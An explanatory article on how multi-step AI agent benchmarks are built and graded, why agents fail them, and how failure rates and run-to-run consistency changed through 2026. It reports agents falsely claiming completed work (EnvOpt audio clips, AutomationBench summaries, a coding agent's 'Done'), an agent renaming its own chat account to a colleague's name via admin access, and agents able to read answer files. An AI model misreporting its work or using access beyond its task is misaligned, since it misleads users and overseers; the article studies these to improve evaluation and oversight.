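# Why AI agents fail multi-step tasks in simulated tests, and whether checkpoints help

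## How multi-step agent tasks are simulated and graded

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. A language model alone only turns text into more text, but if it can use a browser, a command line or a company's booking system and receives the result of each action, it can attempt a whole office task, such as filling in a tax form or changing a hotel reservation. Such tasks can take dozens of actions, and agents often go wrong along the way.

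Researchers study these failures mostly in simulated evaluations, which are tests run in a copy or model of a workplace, website or computer, where the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. One common diagnosis is that nothing checks the agent's work during the task, and the usual proposed remedy is a "checkpoint". To judge that diagnosis, readers need to know how the tests work and what "checkpoint" means, since people use the word for at least three different things.

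### The agent loop and the harness

Most agents run some version of a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, which is a line or two of reasoning about what to do next, and then names an action, such as a search or a click. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns an observation, such as search results, a new page or an error message. The thought, action and observation are added to the end of the context, the text the model reads before it writes anything further. For tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought instead of requiring one before every action.

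In this scheme, a thought is an action that changes the context but not the outside world. A wrong thought does no damage by itself, though it stays in the context and later actions may build on it, whereas a wrong action has outside effects that reasoning alone can't undo. A run's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations.

The harness is the software around the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides it into three procedures: one builds the context that the model sees, one executes the action and collects the observation, and one decides when the run ends. Any of them can contribute to a failure. For example, in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, a welcome pop-up covered the firm's file-sharing site. A harness that presented web pages to the model as text got stuck behind the pop-up, while one that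 worked from the visual page had less trouble with it but clicked on wrong elements more often.

Harnesses also contain the rules for what happens when a step goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists permissions, retries, timeouts and stopping policies among their parts, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds when to validate work and how to recover from failures. So a harness may already contain checks, and two agents built on the same model may work under very different amounts of supervision. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), when one benchmark of coding agents kept the prompt, budget and workspace fixed, changing the harness moved scores almost as much as changing the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the "agent" under test as the harness and the model together. A published failure rate therefore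 reflects both, even when the headline names only the model.

### The parts of a simulated evaluation

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test in which a customer wants to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. Every run starts from the same known set of made-up records, so changes from earlier runs don't carry over. In these records, the booking has an empty list of special requests and a support ticket is open. The agent can change the records only through the tools the test provides. A second language model plays the customer. The customer's opening message leaves out the booking reference, and the model supplies it only if the agent asks.

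The simulated customer and the agent see different information. In *τ-bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of customer service in retail and air travel, the simulated customer has private instructions that the agent cannot read. The customer sees the conversation but not the agent's interactions with the database. If the agent announces a refund it never made, the customer cannot check the claim and so will not contradict it.

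Xu and colleagues built a larger simulation, an imaginary start-up with its own code repository, file share, planning board and chat service, all running on real open-source software with mock data. Language models play the agent's co-workers, each with a written profile of name, role, responsibilities and projects. The agent gets a browser, a code editor, a terminal and a task in plain English. In one task, it has to complete a section of a US tax form from a spreadsheet and a set of instructions, and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues wanted each task to be clear enough that a human worker could do it without going back to the person who set it, though the worker might still need to ask co-workers.

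All this takes a lot of work (about 3,000 hours for TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks), and the simulation can still go wrong. When Xu et al. examined runs of an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues, they found one in which an ambiguous role description had caused trouble, and corrected it. The written task can also be at fault. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found such a problem. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader looks in one particular place, a competent agent can fail by saving it elsewhere.

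The last part is the grader, which decides whether the run succeeded. The agent must not have access to it. *WildClawBench*, for example, adds the correct answers and grading scripts only after the agent has finished.

### Grading the final state

In the quiet-room test, the agent might collect the booking reference, look up the reservation and tell the customer that it has added the request, yet leave the list of special requests empty. A grader that checked only the closing message might pass this run.

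Final-state grading checks the records after the run. Microsoft's test compares a digital fingerprint of the whole database with the fingerprint of the database as it should be. The agent passes only if the request is on the booking and the ticket shows the right resolution, but it can choose its own steps. Microsoft argues against prescribing the order of tool calls because an agent might open the ticket first, skip a redundant lookup or retry after a temporary error and still do the job properly.

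Some requirements can't be checked in the database. In the quiet-room test, the agent must also tell the customer that the room is subject to availability, so a judge model answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the reply. *τ-bench* handles this by multiplying two scores, each 0 or 1, so a run fails if either is 0. The first score is for a final database identical to the correct one, and the second is for replies that contain all the necessary information.

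*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that a single check on the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which the task was to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report truthfully on the delivery. In two runs, the agent made the same premature attempt, which the tool rejected. The agent then apologised for the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. Both runs received full reward because the grading program checked only the final state.

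Final-state grading can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor to *τ-bench* by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Even so, the records are far better evidence of whether the work got done than the agent's own account.

### Three meanings of "checkpoint"

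In TheAgentCompany, a checkpoint is a milestone that earns points. One task asks the agent to manage a sprint, a short period of planned work, for a database project. Moving the unfinished issues to the next sprint earns 2 points and notifying the people responsible earns 1. Downloading the code and running a script on it is worth 2, sharing a report 2, and revising the report after a manager's feedback 1. In the example that Xu and colleagues work through, the agent earns 4 of the 8 points. Half of the benchmark's partial score depends on the share of points earned and half on full completion, which counts as either 0 or 1:

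0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

Such a grading checkpoint measures how far the agent got. It does not stop the agent or warn it of anything.

A control checkpoint does intervene in the run, because the agent cannot continue until a rule, a program, another model or a person approves. If the sprint task had one, it might hold back the messages to colleagues until the project manager had confirmed the list of issues. The simplest version is a gate, a fixed rule that allows or rejects one proposed action.

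Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved state to which a run can return. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other ways of controlling agents and notes that restoring a snapshot brings back only what the snapshot contains. It can return a test database to its earlier condition, but it can't unsend a message. A restored agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

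The different meanings of "checkpoint" are easy to confuse. A benchmark "with checkpoints" may involve no supervision of the agent, and software that "checkpoints" an agent every few minutes may only be saving its state, including any mistakes it has made.

Oversight is the broader term for checks, made by something other than the acting agent, that can stop, correct or redirect the run. The checker need not be a person. The controls that Wang and colleagues compare range from fixed rules that block forbidden actions, through software tests and model judges, to human reviewers with a veto. An agent rereading its own work does not count as oversight in this sense, and neither does grading a run after it has ended. Tests and model judges are a borderline case because on their own they only detect problems. They count as oversight when the harness acts on their results.

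### The run with the renamed account

One released run from TheAgentCompany, which Wang and colleagues describe from its trajectory, illustrates these terms. Amazon's Nova Pro model had to get the address of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, through the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent had an administrator's login to the chat. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people of that name. The agent guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for a wiki page and tried two web searches, all without success. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and asked for the repository's address in a message that began "Hi Alex". Every later prompt to continue got the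 same reply, that the agent was waiting for Alex Turner, 81 times in all. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under the wrong name. (Xu and colleagues describe the agent as renaming another user. The released trajectory shows that it renamed itself.)

The first mistake in a run is the earliest step that is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment. Here, that step is changing the account's name, because nothing in the task called for altering the directory. Wang and colleagues also trace the trouble to that decision. Opening the user page was defensible, since it was one place to look for Alex Turner. The 81 turns of waiting are more noticeable, but they come much later. It is less clear whether the renaming led to the misdirected message, because the trajectory shows only the order of the steps, and the two could be separate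 mistakes.

Recovery means solving the task despite an earlier mistake. The agent could have noticed its mistake, because the directory showed the duplicate name and the header of the direct message showed that it was writing to Mike Chen. A message to the right person might still have saved the task, but it would not have fixed the directory. A grader that checked only for the repository and the server would then have passed the run with the account still renamed.

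A silent failure is a failed run that shows no error and ends looking like a success. The unrecorded hotel request fits this definition fully. The renamed-account run fits it only partly, because it showed no error but clearly never finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a silent failure by a coding agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The agent had put the work on a new branch of the main repository, but the change request it was supposed to update drew on a branch in a contributor's separate copy.

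For the case of the renamed account, Wang and colleagues suggest three controls: a rule against editing the user directory in a task that only needs to read it, a check on the recipient before a message is sent, and a limit on identical waiting turns that triggers a call for help. The first two could be simple automatic gates. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have left the account renamed. All of this is a judgement from reading the trajectory, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agent with the controls. Even if a gate had blocked the renaming, the agent would still have had to work out how to find Alex Turner.

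## Failure rates on simulated work, and how they have changed

The widely repeated claim that AI agents fail 70% of office tasks comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. Xu and colleagues tested a dozen language models on its 175 tasks, which cover software development, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. In their first results, from December 2024, the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks. The May 2025 version included newer models, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3%, leaving the roughly 70% that the claim refers to.

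That failure rate was for the best agent at the time, and most did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6% of tasks in the main harness and 4.0% in one that split the work among several agents. There, a main agent handed web tasks to a browsing agent, which often ran out of steps and then failed to resume its earlier work when it received a revised plan. The rise from 24% to 30% can't be attributed to the models alone either, because the newer models also ran in a newer version of the harness.

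Partial credit raised Gemini's score by nine points, to 39.3%. All of that increase came from failed tasks, and the scoring formula counts points earned on a failed task at half their value, so the average failed task had earned about 26% of its available points. In most failures, the agent therefore probably left more than the last step undone.

Agents did best on software development, though many people would find it the hardest work in the firm. They did worst on data science, administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Some of those tasks involved filling in spreadsheets, collecting information from several colleagues or reading scanned images. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding because it has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas companies keep their administrative records private. Agents also made some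 mistakes that would be odd in a human employee. One asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, and the colleague recommended someone, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting that person.

Xu and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about whole jobs. They chose mostly straightforward tasks whose results a program could check, and did not try to cover everything people in an occupation do.

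*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests agents on customer relationship management, the upkeep of a company's sales and service records. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks in a single turn but only about 35% when the task took a conversation of several turns. The best agents completed more than 83% of single-turn tasks that followed a set workflow. They were poor at recognising confidential information, and prompts that improved this often made them worse at the task itself.

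Both benchmarks' results come from models that are now several generations old. Agents in late 2026 complete many more tasks but still fail often on most of the newer tests.

### Everyday tasks in late 2026

The broadest recent test of ordinary work is ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that develops a personal AI agent, launched on 24 November 2026. Its designers derived 100 tasks from patterns in more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a typical task as a request of about 43 words with a workspace of about 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendar exports and saved web pages. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar accounts or a malicious instruction.

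A program grades ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a judge model checks the agent's work against a total of 721 short criteria, 381 of which concern safety. An agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion.

The launch results covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first at 62.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 19 models and 84,600 runs in a version dated 4 December. The leaders stayed the same, and the average pass rate across all combinations of model and harness was 42.9%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8% of its runs.

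These averages combine three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts and greatly affect some models' scores. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% overall but reached 66.4% at its highest effort, more than any other model. Its best result was 70.0%, in a harness called Pi. All these figures are for single attempts, and agents passed a task on all three of three attempts much less often.

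Omission was the most common cause of failure in the launch data. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents left out required information in 51% of failures, and in 87% of those cases they had already collected it. One task was to choose a restaurant for dinner after work and write a short note about it. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Koc reports that 331 runs failed solely because the note did not name the files that supported the choice on budget or timing.

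This criterion follows from the request, which asked for "the exact files you used" in deciding on budget and timing, and the agents ignored that part of the instruction. Still, a person who only wanted somewhere to eat would have been happy with nearly all of the notes, so the 71% failure rate on this task is a poor measure of how useful the work was.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that 15.7% of runs in the launch results failed at least one safety criterion. With the additional models included, the share was 17.1%. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed on safety.

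On one task about freight charges, 40.2% of runs failed a criterion that prohibited recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or an early release of funds. On another task, 76.4% of runs failed a criterion that required proper planning for a child's pickup from school, which an agent could fail by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that these figures do not count actual payments or children left waiting. They did not rate how serious each failure was or how likely it was to cause harm.

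The judge model makes mistakes too. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. Among the 278 decisions with a clear human answer, the people confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge's fails are wrong more often than its passes. Because one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run, the real pass rate could be somewhat higher than the published one. Nobody checked this directly, because the human graders did not assess complete runs. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test and finished third.

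### Longer workflows and professional work

ShellBench tasks mostly end in a note, a reply or an edited file. Other benchmarks simulate longer work across several programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks on a real desktop with 31 simulated web services, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through email and a bank account. Halfway through, a new email changes the situation. The agent also has to recover an employee's details from an old report and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

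In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped verification.

OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a much higher score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, which averages the credit earned on every task whether or not the agent finished, so it does not show that the completion rate more than tripled. It also covers only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that learn from exploring new environments, puts this offline set at 82 of the 108 tasks.

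The nearest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% on the full set. On the offline set, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. So models have improved, but by less than a jump from 20.6% to 72.6% would suggest. GPT-6 Astra's full-completion rate can't be higher than its partial score and is probably well below it.

The gain on AutomationBench is easier to interpret because the benchmark gives no partial credit. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications for Zapier, which sells software for connecting such applications. The agent gets one instruction and has to find the right functions among about 500.

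In an example task, an online meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must look up the priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority event and post a message with the identifiers of both. A program then checks whether the final records are exactly right. Extra actions can also cause a run to fail, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the company.

In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of these tasks. OpenAI later reported pass rates of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

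In April, agents often reported success on runs they had failed. Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Shepard and Salimans describe agents that gave up searching too early, or looked only in the customer database when the information was in a spreadsheet. Others handled only some of the twelve emails on a list, then wrote a summary as though they had handled them all. As in ShellBench, much of the trouble was work that the agents left out.

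Failure rates are also high on specialist assignments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026) reported on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers gathered 1,490 assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part, from more than 250 professionals. The agents work with real software on isolated Windows and Linux machines, and graders compare their files with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

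The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest tier, the average across systems was 2.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness completed none. The abstract of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives an average below 1% for that tier. The benchmark's makers keep adding tasks, so the two averages may come from different releases.

Newer scores on this benchmark are higher but hard to compare. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't say whether this is a partial score or a pass rate. Snorkel AI, a data company that publishes leaderboards, lists a pass rate of 47.5% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The lower figure is most likely due to a difference in tasks or scoring, not a weaker model.

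Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has changed even faster. Marten, Shaw and Konwinski report in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had the best score on the 74 tasks in the August 2026 release, at 34.4%. The next version, which has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, appeared soon afterwards, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on it. The best score on version 4.1 is already 71.2%.

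Scores on some benchmarks are still low, however. MBABench 2.0, another benchmark on Snorkel AI's leaderboards, has 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra in Codex, passes 15.8% of them.

The table gives the leading scores for each test as of the dates shown. Scores on the same test are comparable only if the tasks and the definition of success are the same.

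| Benchmark | What is simulated | What counts as success | Score | Model or agent | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Software firm with simulated colleagues, 175 tasks | Every grading checkpoint | 30.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025, Xu and colleagues |
| CRMArena-Pro | Customer relationship management | Task success | About 58% single-turn, 35% multi-turn | Leading agents | 2025, *CRMArena-Pro* |
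| ShellBench, all effort settings | Personal workspace with messy files, 100 tasks | Every required correctness and safety criterion | 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026, Koc and colleagues |
| ShellBench, highest effort | Same | Same | 66.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026, Koc and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Desktop computer and web services | Full credit on a task | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026, XLANG Lab |
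| OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Same, without internet access | Average partial credit | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026, OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | 47 business applications | Correct final records, no partial credit | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026, OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments in real software | Complete and correct product | 26.2% | GPT-5.5 in Codex | July 2026, PYMNTS |
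| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Same | Pass rate | 47.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026, Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line work, 74 tasks | Passing the task's checks | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | August 2026, Marten, Shaw and Konwinski |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line work | Share of tasks resolved | 71.2% | Copilot Fusion | Late 2026, Snorkel AI |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets, 101 tasks | Pass rate | 15.8% | Astra in Codex | Late 2026, Snorkel AI |

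### How strict grading lowers scores

Failure rates for AI agents vary from test to test, even for the same model. GPT-6 Astra failed 37.5% of its runs on ShellBench, 42.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 58.6% on AutomationBench. The harness accounts for some of the variation. On MBABench, Astra scores 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. On ShellBench, changing the harness typically changed a model's score by 8.3 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness could change the score by 47.9 points. Among the five best models, though, the choice of harness mattered slightly more than the choice of model.

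Grading has a large effect too. Suppose that an agent meets each criterion with a probability of 95%, and that success on one criterion does not affect the others. The chance of meeting all *n* criteria is then 0.95 to the power *n*. ShellBench's 90 judged tasks have about eight criteria each, and OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 grading checkpoints per task:

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%

The same agent, equally careful on every point, would fail a third of the tasks in one test and three-quarters in the other.

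Real failures are not independent in this way. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit on OSWorld 2.0 and completed a fifth of the tasks. It would have completed almost none if its failures were independent, but its mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it did not complete, it still earned about 43% of the credit on average, compared with 26% for uncompleted tasks on TheAgentCompany.

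On ShellBench, 48.3% of all runs would pass if only correctness counted, but adding the safety criteria lowers this to 42.9%. The difference of 5.4 percentage points comes from runs that met the correctness criteria but failed on safety. Such failures matter to users, for example when their bank details end up in the wrong email, and a report that gave only one of the two pass rates would not show how common they are.

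Shepard and Salimans defend all-or-nothing grading by arguing that businesses do not want partially completed workflows. This is a good argument when the agent works alone. If it updates eight of twelve customer records and reports that it has finished, someone has to discover the problem before they can fix it, and may find it easier to redo the whole job. XLANG Lab publishes both a pass-or-fail score and a partial-credit score, objecting that pass-or-fail grading treats an agent that made no progress the same as one that missed only a final check. Full completion is the better measure for anyone planning to leave an agent unattended, while partial credit is more useful for tracking progress or for work that a person will finish. Even then, partial credit tends to overstate how much the agent helped, because it does not count the effort of finding what is missing.

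### Tests that stay difficult by design

Benchmark designers also choose tasks because agents fail them. A test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Shepard and Salimans began with workflows that had drawn negative feedback from Zapier's customers, then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, giving wrong entries names similar to those of the right ones, and writing company rules that override the obvious choice. They made the private tasks, which determine the published ranking, harder still.

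Shepard and Salimans also kept a set of simple tasks without these complications. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 97% of the simple tasks and 1.5% of the main benchmark. With hints about which functions to use, it scored around 80% to 100% even on the difficult tasks. So the failure rate above 90% in April 2026 applies to tasks they had selected and adjusted to be hard for the models of the time, not to business tasks in general.

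The tasks that different models solved overlapped little. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 71% of the tasks that Opus 4.7 passed, although their overall scores were almost identical. A company could not have used the overall scores to predict whether either model would succeed at a particular job.

Once agents do well on a benchmark, its designers usually replace it because, as Marten, Shaw and Konwinski put it, "We need a harder benchmark." Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the first OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, and 20.6% on the second. It scored 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 21.1% on version 3.0. In both cases its failure rate rose to about 79%, though the model had not changed.

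A new version of a benchmark is not always harder for every model. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 33.8% on 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0, though differences in settings may explain part of the rise from 3.0 to 4.0.

Headlines about the newest benchmarks could therefore show agents failing most tasks year after year, even while the agents improved quickly. Comparing successive models on the same test is a better way to measure progress. On AutomationBench, the best score rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to 41.4% a few months later. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper *Terminal-Bench* reports that all the leading agents scored below 65% on version 2.0 of that benchmark when it came out. Agents have now largely solved its lightly revised successor. These comparisons also have a weakness, because developers can train models for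 a familiar kind of test. This is one reason Shepard and Salimans keep at least half of their tasks private.

ShellBench is probably closer to ordinary use than the others, because its tasks are modeled on common requests. But most of its tasks also include a complication, such as conflicting records or a trap, and most real requests probably don't.

### Human baselines

The 70% failure rate on TheAgentCompany is hard to judge because there is no human result under the same rules to compare it with. Xu and colleagues wanted to test professionals but lacked the resources. Human employees would presumably do much better than 30% on tasks that Xu and colleagues describe as fairly simple, but nobody knows how many of the 175 they would complete perfectly at the first attempt.

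Two people worked through every OSWorld 2.0 task from start to finish before XLANG Lab accepted it, and the team removed tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous. This shows that people can do the work, but it doesn't give a human pass rate, because the same people were also checking the tasks, and the team corrected a task or its grading when they disagreed. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task likewise comes with a solution written by a person, which shows only that at least one expert could solve it. The assignments in Agents' Last Exam would normally take a professional between a few hours and several weeks, according to estimates.

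Shepard and Salimans relied on models even to check whether a task was solvable, counting it as solvable if a model could do it with hints. They acknowledge that reviewing all of their generated tasks by hand was impractical, so some of the tasks that agents fail may be unrealistic or impossible.

People would fail some of these tests too. If they were asked to choose a restaurant and list the files they used to decide, many would send the restaurant's name and forget the list.

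## Running the same task many times

The average pass rates in the previous section don't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, several models attempted an expense reimbursement three times each. Qwen scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its last. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 every time. The software started from the same state before each run, so the differences came from the agents. With only one run per model, the test would have put either Qwen or Gemini far ahead, depending on whether it used the first run or the last.

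### At least once, or every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

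Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on ten tasks. It may solve six of the tasks every time and the other four never, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%. Or it may solve each of the ten tasks 60% of the time, in which case pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%. In the first case, an employer could give the agent only the six tasks it can do, but in the second, someone would have to check every piece of work.

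A high pass@k helps in practice only if the user can tell which attempt was correct, either by checking in person or by using a verifier, a program or model that judges the attempts. The failed attempts must also do no damage, which is easier to ensure in a test that resets its database than in a company where the agent issues real refunds. The gain can still be large. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs beat the average run by 19.4 percentage points for one model on a set of coding tasks.

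### Which tasks the failures fall on

ShellBench ran each task three times under the same conditions. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, which passed 62.5% of its runs, succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If every task had offered the same independent 62.5% chance, those figures would have been 94.7% and 24.4%:

1 − 0.375³ ≈ 94.7%

0.625³ ≈ 24.4%

Astra was therefore much more consistent than a weighted coin. It failed 24.9% of tasks all three times, whereas the coin would have done so on about 5%. Another 26.3% of tasks had mixed results. The published figures average over different harnesses and effort settings, which may explain some of this consistency, but most of it is probably because some tasks are harder for Astra than others.

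In the same data, Astra failed 37.5% of its runs. About two-thirds of those failures (24.9 of the 37.5 percentage points) were on tasks it failed every time, and the rest were on tasks it solved at least once.

Three runs are too few to show that a task is beyond an agent. If the chance of success is 20%, all three attempts will fail about half the time. ThinkingBox-Bench, the benchmark that includes the quiet-room booking, is more informative because Microsoft ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times with each of 12 models. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its runs. It solved 91.12% of the tasks at least once but only 25.25% (128 tasks) all 20 times. It had mixed results on 334 tasks and never passed the other 45.

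Two other models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6, passed almost the same share of their runs, 37.91% and 37.66%. Kimi solved 84.22% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70.02% for Opus, but Opus solved 13.81% of them all twenty times, compared with 3.16% for Kimi. Kimi would be the better choice for someone who can check the results reliably, and Opus for someone who can't, though neither is fit to work unattended on most of these tasks.

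Weaker agents fail more predictably. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Because few tasks had mixed results, its total score barely changed between sessions, with 103 successes in 512 runs in the first and 97 in the second. A benchmark score can be fairly stable even when the result of a particular task varies between runs.

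*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports a broader count from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use everyday and professional software. The count covers 22 models with three runs per task, or 2,286 model-task pairs. The models failed all three runs in 65.0% of pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5% and had mixed results in 22.5%.

The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of an agent's failed runs that were on tasks it solved in at least one other run.

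| Agent and test | Runs per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Failed runs on tasks solved at least once | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | 3 | 48.8% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 34% | Faisal |
| GPT-5.4, ThinkingBox-Bench | 20 | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% | 74% | Microsoft |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ThinkingBox-Bench | 20 | 13.8% | 56.2% | 30.0% | 52% | Microsoft |
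| Kimi-K2.6, ThinkingBox-Bench | 20 | 3.2% | 81.1% | 15.8% | 75% | Microsoft |
| 22 models, Toolathlon | 3 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 15% | Lee |
| Small coding agent | 8 | 7.8% | 27.3% | 64.8% | 19% | *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* |

The column depends heavily on the number of runs, since more attempts give an agent more chances to solve a task once. The first two rows don't show that GPT-5.4 is less consistent than Astra.

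### Princeton's reliability metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The Princeton team tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

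Outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The metric is designed to exclude ability, so an agent that always fails scores 1. With only five runs, it slightly overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

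An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page shows an outcome consistency of 0.538 from the earlier version, which is what 14 unanimous tasks out of 26 would give. The Princeton team also closed several loopholes that let agents look up GAIA's answers, including a file containing the correct answer in a directory the agent could read.

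Fault robustness compares accuracy when tools break with accuracy when they work:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, capped at 1

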